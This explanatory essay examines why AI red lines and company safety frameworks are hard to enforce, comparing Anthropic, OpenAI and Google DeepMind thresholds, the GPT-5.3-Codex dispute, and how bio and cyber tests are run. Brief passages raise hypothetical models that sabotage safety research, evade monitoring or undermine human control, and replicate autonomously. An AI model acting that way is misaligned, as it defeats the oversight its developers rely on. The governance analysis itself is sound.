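# Why oversight and red lines for AI development are hard to enforce

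## What a red line for AI is and what it needs in order to bind

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that nobody may cross. It can be an ability that no AI system should have, a use that nobody should make of one, or a point at which a developer must stop work or hold back a release. Since 2023, large AI companies have published related limits for their own systems, most of which concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. California has since written such policies into law, and the European Union has written them into official guidance. A limit binds if it changes what a developer does when keeping it puts the developer at a disadvantage, and experts disagree about how many of the published limits would do this.

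### The models, and where a limit can apply

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, analyse images and operate software, whereas most older AI programs did only one job. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

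Most of that work is training. Developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then refine it with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The company's own staff may use the model first, to write software or help with research, and outsiders usually learn little about this internal use. The company can release the model to the public through a website or a paid connection that it controls, or it can put the weights online. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and its developer can no longer withdraw or restrict it.

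A limit may apply to training, internal use or release, because the dangers differ. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a separate condition for each. A company using the template would not release a model that can help with chemical or biological weapons until its refusals and filters were strong enough to deny malicious users real help. If a model can automate AI research, the company must explain, before its own staff use the model, why it will not, for instance, sabotage safety research. The company must have protection against theft in place before it even develops such a model, since a thief can copy unreleased weights.

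### The vocabulary

Rules for a road bridge can illustrate the terms. Suppose an engineer works out that lorries above ten tonnes strain the deck. Ten tonnes is a threshold. Having heavy lorries cross one at a time at walking pace is a safeguard. "If a lorry weighs more than ten tonnes, we will clear the bridge before it crosses" is an if-then commitment. "No lorry above thirty tonnes crosses, ever" is a red line. The council publishes all of this, and how it weighs lorries, in a leaflet, which corresponds to what AI companies call a safety framework.

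For AI, a capability threshold is a specified level of ability that triggers a stated response. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His threshold is the ability to give a malicious person step-by-step advice that gives them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent, and he imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

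The safeguards in this example are measures that lower the risk from a capable model: access limits, misuse filters, monitoring, and protection of the weights. Once they work, the developer may go ahead. A red line in the strict sense allows no such exception, but writers use the term loosely, and a threshold becomes a red line whenever no adequate safeguard exists. Red lines also exist outside company policy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) credits a *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, issued in 2025, to the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

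### Where the practice came from

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta" late that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three companies presented their frameworks as first attempts. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's document, the latest numbered 3.4.

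At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted, a practice of three companies became a commitment by sixteen. The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each of them to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company had chosen them. The hardest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not bring the risk back under the threshold. In a softer commitment, 27 nations agreed to work together on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New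 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), in its latest count from December 2025, lists twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. Some important developers never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai.

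### Six requirements

A published limit needs six things before it can be expected to bind: clear wording, a valid test, a decision on whether a model has crossed the line, a set action if it has, a check by someone outside, and a penalty for violating the limit.

A red line is worded clearly enough if two informed people, given the same facts about a model, would agree on which side of the line the model falls. Karnofsky puts a figure on "substantial chance" for this reason. Some frameworks have no line at all. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but none in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia.

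Testing whether a model has crossed a red line is difficult. The ideal experiment for Karnofsky's threshold would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run it, since it would mean producing and releasing weapons. Testers therefore use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and argue that a model which fails those would fail the real task too. This argument works only if they have used better prompts, extra tools or further training to get the best performance the model is capable of, which the field calls elicitation. METR found an intention to do this in seven of the twelve frameworks.

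Someone must then have the authority to decide what the results mean. In METR's template, a committee and an outside organisation review the evidence and decide which abilities they can rule out. Real companies are often vaguer about who decides. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the company's executives.

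To bind, a red line also needs a consequence fixed in advance. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, and in its recommendations it described the company's thresholds as "effectively non-binding". xAI could find that a model breaches a threshold and still release it.

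A company can carry out all the steps described so far by itself, and it has money at stake in the result. A red line therefore needs a check from outside, and existing commitments are weak on this point. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

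The Seoul text does not include the last requirement, a penalty. METR's template is stricter than most, with a yearly outside audit and anonymous reporting of breaches by employees, but it has no penalty either. A company can hardly fine itself, so the penalty has to come from customers, staff, the press or the law. California's SB 53 provides a legal basis. According to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), the law has imposed duties on developers of frontier models since 1 January 2026, and the largest must publish a framework and comply with it.

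All six requirements have to hold at once, so an excellent test cannot make up for a missing decision. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding (an invented figure for illustration), the limit as a whole would hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Layered safeguards are different because one can back up another, as when a filter catches what a refusal missed. If two independent safeguards each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both. In practice the requirements' chances of holding are not independent, and that can help. An outside auditor may catch a weak test, and the prospect of a penalty gives a company reason to word its limits carefully and run its tests well. A company may also keep a limit out of conviction, with no audit and no penalty, but only for as long as the conviction lasts.

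### Stated, observed and verified limits

A limit is stated when a developer has published it, observed when the developer follows it, and verifiable when others can confirm that it did. These differences matter because much of the available evidence covers only what companies have stated.

Events in 2025 show how much the three can differ. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out that a new model might help someone create biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the companies then reported adding stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. So the limits appear to have affected what the companies did. But this account comes largely from the companies, and the added safeguards let them release the models. The cases give little indication of what any of them would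 do with a finished model for which no safeguard worked, which is when keeping a limit becomes expensive. A company whose models never come near a threshold has also observed its limit, but that is even weaker evidence of what it would do in such a case.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary pledges in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Part of this gap may reflect what the companies chose to disclose, because anyone can look for a watermark but outsiders need a company's permission to inspect its security. Without that access, they may be unable to tell whether the company kept its promise.

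### Two views of voluntary limits

Supporters of voluntary thresholds argue that somebody had to start before the science was ready. In 2023 there was little agreement on how to test for a dangerous ability, and a law prescribing that year's tests might have made poor ones mandatory. Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, calls the work "experimenting and prototyping". He adds that people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who expect it never can accept the same if-then commitment, since the second group expects it to require little beyond testing. A company that has promised certain safeguards by a certain level of ability also has to plan and hire for them in time. But he thinks voluntary commitments will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that regulation should end up stricter than the rules developers write for themselves.

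Critics think AI companies' safety commitments create the appearance of control without the substance. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write their own standards and check their own compliance, and that they tend to set a commitment aside when it conflicts with shipping a model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

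Those scores don't settle the argument, because even a supporter would expect two-year-old prototypes to score low against nuclear engineering. The direction of change is better evidence, since a prototype should get firmer as the danger it was built for comes closer. But the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Karnofsky had recommended that kind of condition in 2024, so that careful companies would not simply lose to careless ones. A supporter can therefore call the condition part of the design, but a withdrawn pledge is harder to defend that way.

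The way the law developed gives supporters a better case. California requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk. Companies had tried out both ideas first, so this is roughly the move from practice to regulation that Karnofsky hoped for. The Midas Project's objection still partly holds, however, because California requires these developers to comply with frameworks they wrote themselves.

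## How safety frameworks word a capability threshold

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they wrote themselves, so enforcement depends heavily on how they worded them. An outsider can accuse a company of crossing a threshold only if the company has defined one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for similar dangers but word them very differently.

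Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. The OpenAI wording below comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version at issue in the disputes of 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

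| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
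| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or brings "double the rate of progress" | High: works like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: improves models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | Has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI |

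"Uplift" is the field's word for the help a model gives beyond what people could manage without it.

For known biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same attacker, someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind describes an attacker with limited resources, so a biology graduate with a rich backer fits the other two descriptions but arguably not this one. Anthropic has a further threshold for new weapons. It requires that a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, and that the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

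One cell in the table is empty because Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking ability. At OpenAI, a finding that a model is extremely good at hacking could stop development.

The companies set their thresholds for AI research at different amounts of acceleration. Suppose automation made a company's models improve three times as fast as before for half a year. Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, which requires a doubling. OpenAI would not have reached the fivefold speed-up in its Critical threshold, though it could still cross that threshold with an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether its models were improving "substantially" faster. It could hardly deny this for a threefold speed-up, but a speed-up of 1.3 times would be debatable. The word "any" in its other threshold is also ambiguous, because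 a model that can do the work of any team at Google might be able to replace at least one team or every team.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI attaches the strictest response to its thresholds. A model that reaches a High threshold for biology or cyberattack needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Reaching High in AI research triggers only the security controls. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard without having built it, but elsewhere in the same document OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The full document therefore makes a stronger promise than the table of thresholds alone.

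Google DeepMind's thresholds for biology and cyberattack apply to release outside the company. Before such a release, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept it. Internal use and further training can continue without a safety case. The thresholds for AI research also cover high-risk internal use, but not further development. The company recommends a security level for protecting model weights at each threshold, but allows itself to use another level that it judges adequate. It also aims to inform governments if a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the April version an improvement overall, but objected that it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

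Anthropic's table of responses lists the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following alone. The two columns are similar for known biological weapons. The company undertakes to keep its existing protections, including filters that screen conversations and controls on who may use the model without those filters, and it expects to meet the industry standard continuously. The columns differ much more for automated AI research. The industry recommendation is to make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could do catastrophic harm with the model or its stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, log and analyse its internal AI development, test the model's behaviour, and publish a risk report that at least one outside party reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s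 RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Comparing the three companies' thresholds alone would miss most of the differences in how their frameworks respond when a model crosses one. If the same model crossed all three thresholds for automated research, OpenAI's framework would call for a halt, Google DeepMind's for a safety case before release or risky internal use, and Anthropic's mainly for security work and disclosure.

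### Ability, outcome and baseline

A threshold can describe what a model can do or what happens in the world because of it. OpenAI's biology thresholds describe what a model can do. Testers can, at least in principle, check for an ability before release, without estimating how many terrorists there are. But an ability may be harmless in practice, for instance if nobody who wants a weapon can get the materials. In that case, the company pays for safeguards that protect against little.

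Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" makes the threshold depend on outcomes. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so anyone applying the threshold has to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how many would die. This is closer to what people care about but harder for an outsider to check, because two analysts who agree about what the model can do can still disagree about what terrorists would do with it. The company's threshold for accelerated research depends even more strictly on an outcome, because the model must have "been used to accelerate AI development", which means the threshold can be crossed only after the acceleration has begun. OpenAI tries to address this problem by pairing a lagging indicator, the fivefold speed-up, with a leading one, the superhuman research agent.

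"Additional" harm, or "counterfactual" assistance, also has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. With these fixed baselines, a developer can't make a large total increase look small by comparing each model only with the one before it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon without AI, and each new model adds one percentage point. The tenth model adds ten points compared with no AI, but only one compared with the ninth model.

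The moving baseline can return, though, when a company judges whether its safeguards are good enough. At this step, Google DeepMind may take into account that other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker protection, in which case its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for each company individually, but if several companies apply it to each other, the total risk still rises even though no single model adds much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes this as a way for standards to weaken collectively. To address this, Anthropic has its risk reports cover absolute risk as well, and requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

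The wording of a threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof. Most thresholds describe what a model can do, so a company can continue while the evidence is unclear. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a model reaches one of the lower, "tracked" levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Poor tests therefore lead to earlier safeguards. OpenAI got a similar effect without changing the wording of its threshold. It had not yet concluded that its Astra model had critical abilities when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule them out.

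OpenAI sets a capability threshold only for dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that testers can measure the ability. Several other dangers, including help with nuclear weapons and the ability to survive and replicate without human help, have no threshold and are on a list for further research. The measurement criterion is defensible, because a threshold that nobody can test would be of limited use, but it leaves the weakest commitments for the dangers people understand least.

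### Words and numbers

Numbers seem the obvious cure for vague wording. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how far they help.

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean AI systems improving twice as fast, or researchers getting twice as much done. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips. In notes on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the first, and it changed the text in April. Its example is a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than the 18-fold that comes from doubling nine.

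In July Anthropic decided that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only make up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. For example, the yearly gain might have dropped from ninefold to threefold without the tools but stayed at ninefold with them. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but the pace would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and a steady pace may simply stay steady. The drawback of this wording is that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

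Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A week after the July revision took effect, people could already disagree about how it applied to real models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

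Anthropic has also had trouble with the numerical requirements in its safety policy. The first version, from 2023, required tests every three months, a set share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold safety buffer between the level that sets off an alarm and the level that is dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed the first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic prompting techniques, and that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged the resulting danger to be minimal. In October 2024, it extended the testing interval to six months and replaced several of the figures with general requirements.

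There is a fair case for that change. Rushing a test to meet a date makes nobody safer, and Anthropic reported that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of better methods. But the company could report a three-day delay only because the rule contained a date. A requirement to show that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold has replaced the prescribed tests, and a company that falls short of it can argue with its critics indefinitely about whether it did.

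### Compute and perplexity as substitutes

Lawmakers have preferred to set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easy to count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 operations, including those used in later refinement. These figures determine which developers have to do assessments and are not meant to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

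A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times its number of weights times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Two people doing this calculation will get about the same answer, and a developer can do it before training starts. No capability threshold lets a developer calculate in advance whether a model will cross it.

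The weakness of a compute threshold is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. If training methods became three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needed 10^26 operations this year could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. An equally capable model would then fall below both legal thresholds. A model can also improve after training through better tools, or by working longer on each problem. For a while Anthropic partly addressed these problems by counting "effective" compute, which treats gains in efficiency as extra operations, and by testing again after a fourfold increase or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute is a more meaningful measure than a raw count of operations, but it is harder for outsiders to reproduce because efficiency has to be estimated.

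In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly proposed an industry-wide measure of capability based on perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. At each position in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Take the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the tokens that really came next. Perplexity is then

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

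If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity is measured on the finished model, so it reflects improvements in training methods that a count of operations misses. It also changes gradually, whereas a score on a test of a few hundred questions may jump or reach its maximum. However, developers would need to follow common rules for their results to be comparable. They split text into tokens differently, so the raw figures need a correction, and a model whose training data contained the test passages would score misleadingly well. Perplexity on ordinary text also does not show whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory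 procedure. Refinement after training can make a model far more useful to a would-be attacker while leaving its perplexity on ordinary text unchanged or worse. Perplexity, like compute, is therefore better suited to deciding which models need close examination than to setting a red line.

### One threshold, word by word

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is among the clearer ones in the table, but it still contains at least seven terms that two careful readers could apply differently.

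- "Ability". A model may refuse to help until someone strips out its refusals, gives it tools or trains it further. One reader would judge the model as customers meet it, another by the most that anyone could get out of it.
- "Significantly help". The help might raise a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, which doubles it, or from 1 to 20. It might only save time. And this threshold, unlike the one for new weapons, has no stated baseline, so the comparison could be with a search engine or with last year's models.
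- "Individuals or groups". Three friends are a group, and so is an organisation of two hundred people who can divide the work among them.
- "Basic technical backgrounds". Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A microbiology graduate has grown bacteria in a laboratory. A software engineer very likely has not.
- "Create/obtain and deploy". Suppose a model is excellent on production and useless on dispersal. On a strict reading of "and" it falls short. On a looser one, help with the hardest step is enough.
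- "Serious potential". This could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.
- "Catastrophic damages". In a footnote Anthropic ties catastrophic risk to harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly meet OpenAI's standard and perhaps not Anthropic's.

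If each of the seven terms has only two readings, there are 2⁷, or 128, versions of this threshold. For most models, the choice of version makes no difference, because a very weak model is below all of them and a very strong one is above. The choice matters for models near the threshold, where a company also has the most to gain from a generous reading.

Some of the vagueness is easy to remove. Karnofsky's version of a similar threshold defines several of these terms with figures for the attacker's money, time and chance of success. But nobody can measure that chance directly, so the more exact wording leaves part of the difficulty to the people who design the tests.

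### How the frameworks score

The low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* come partly from this kind of wording. Researchers at SaferAI weighted their criteria and grouped them into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute individual scores.

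Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Companies tended to write "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who makes the final decision.

The SaferAI researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would score 75 percent for governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 percent for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, against a median of 17. Companies could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor right away, since other industries have done so for decades, but most had not. Even the best companies had not got far on thresholds,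 which suggests that vague thresholds come from real difficulty as well as reluctance.

The scores have limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They cover only what companies have written down, so a firm with good practices but a thin document scores poorly. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also involve personal judgment, and the standard adapts earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Anthropic's 34 percent applies to a text that the company replaced in February 2026.

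### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

That same month, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, in a dispute over one sentence in the company's framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that classification. The Midas Project alleged that the company had not applied all the safeguards its framework required for such a model.

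The argument was about safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection against a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The framework's table describes the risk from a High model in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But in the risk column, a passage about models that might get around the company's own monitoring begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

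OpenAI held that the two columns should be read together, so that a model needs the additional safeguards only if it has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. The company did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It regarded the wording as ambiguous and its own conduct as lawful. The critics read the safeguards column as written and concluded that the requirement applied because the model had High cyber ability.

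The text gives some support to both readings. A safeguard exists to deal with a risk, so if the risk arises only in combination with autonomy, it is reasonable to think that the safeguard is needed only then. But OpenAI put no such condition into the threshold or the requirement, where a reader would look for it. Its reading would also make a firm requirement depend on an ability that the company has to assess by improvised means. Long-range autonomy is among the abilities that OpenAI set aside for research, either because testers cannot yet measure them rigorously or because they do no direct harm by themselves, and the company had no threshold or established test for it.

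The entry for long-range autonomy in that list does not resolve the matter. In it, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical abilities in any tracked category. This requirement may apply to every such model, which would favour the critics, or only to those that are also autonomous, which would favour OpenAI.

A watchdog's allegation is not a legal finding, and SaferAI's researchers had noted before the dispute that it was unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework under the California law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices align with the legal requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its internal approach. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents apart from its voluntary policy. Having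 two documents lets a company take more care over the wording of the one regulators will read, but outsiders then have to work out which promises appear in both.

In at least one case, OpenAI interpreted its own wording cautiously, even though this was inconvenient for the company. Its Critical threshold for cyberattack requires a model to work "without human intervention" and to find exploitable flaws "of all severity levels". *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, explains the threshold as the ability to do such work "without a person guiding each step" and leaves out the severity levels. A model that needs an occasional hint from a human would meet this description but could fail the original one. The looser reading made the threshold easier to reach, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it.

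## How a threshold is turned into a test, and what the test can rule out

After a company writes a threshold, its testers have to turn it into something they can run on a computer or in a laboratory. They start with a threat scenario that describes the attacker, the method and the result. They then identify the abilities the attack requires and which of those the attacker would lack without a model. They choose tasks that stand in for these abilities, draw out the model's best performance on them, and compare its score with a warning level they set beforehand. A mistake at any step affects all the later ones. For example, if the scenario overlooks an easier route to a weapon, a model can fail every test and still help someone take that route.

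Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers all of these steps for one model, for both biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### From a biological threshold to a score

Google DeepMind applied one threshold to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold is based on the expected harm that a model would add in a set of reference scenarios, which staff drew up from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. They concede that their estimates of harm are highly uncertain because so few attacks have occurred.

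The easiest tests to run were multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. Testers shuffled the answers and asked each question several times, since a model may favour the first option or give different answers to the same question. Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessors on questions about practical laboratory research, but not on a set about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. A low score is reassuring because an attacker needs this kind of knowledge, but a high score proves little because an attacker also needs many other things.

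Testers then asked open-ended questions suited to different attackers, levels of funding and equipment. Reviewers found the answers mostly accurate, but too vague to act on and seldom better than what is already on the web. Finally, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, trying to get useful help from the model. They compared its help at each stage with a summary of what someone could find using the internet alone. In biology the model mainly saved time. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts weighed all this evidence without a formula and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold.

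In the meantime, the company had recalibrated the alarm to reflect real-world harm more closely. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set it off before the change, and for a while the company could not rule out that this model had reached the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the laboratory questions but, because of the recalibration, did not set off the alarm. The new calibration may well be better, but anyone who knew only which model had set off the alarm would have thought the newer one was weaker.

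### From a cyber threshold to a score

The cyber threshold also depends on expected harm. For this threshold, Google DeepMind's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

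These estimates show which abilities would make an attack much cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $400,000 to write the code that exploits a flaw and $10,000 to send deceptive emails. A model that does half of the coding makes the attack 20 percent cheaper, while one that writes all of the emails makes it only 1 percent cheaper.

The staff settled on four skills: scouting, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. With an outside firm, they built 50 "capture the flag" challenges, which require the model to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model could run commands, write programs and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough to count the challenge as solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this result set off the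 alarm.

The company then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that combine several stages of an attack. The model completed none of them from start to finish, so the company's experts placed it below the threshold. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also set off the alarm without reaching the threshold, according to the document tracker ConductAtlas.

Cyber tests are easier to score than biological ones because a computer can check whether the model found a hidden piece of text, while experts have to judge whether an answer about biology would help a terrorist. But in both fields, experts have to judge how much harm to expect from a model with a given score.

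### What each kind of evidence costs

| Evidence | Cost and speed | What a strong result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Cheap and fast once someone has written the questions | The model has knowledge that an attacker would need | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Agent tasks, such as capture the flag | From under $1 to about $100 a run | The model can do a job by itself in a test system | Whether it could do the same against a defended target |
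| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time for every new model | A skilled questioner gets more from the model than from the web | What a less skilled person would get |
| Controlled trials | Months of work and many paid participants | People do better with the model than without it | Whether the result holds for newer models and real attackers |

Not every model needs all four. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, suggests that testers can usually use question sets to clear a model that is weaker than one already judged safe. For a stronger model, testers check whether it can overcome bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers would otherwise get stuck. If it can overcome all the bottlenecks the testers know of, they simulate large parts of the attack, for instance by having novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory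 work.

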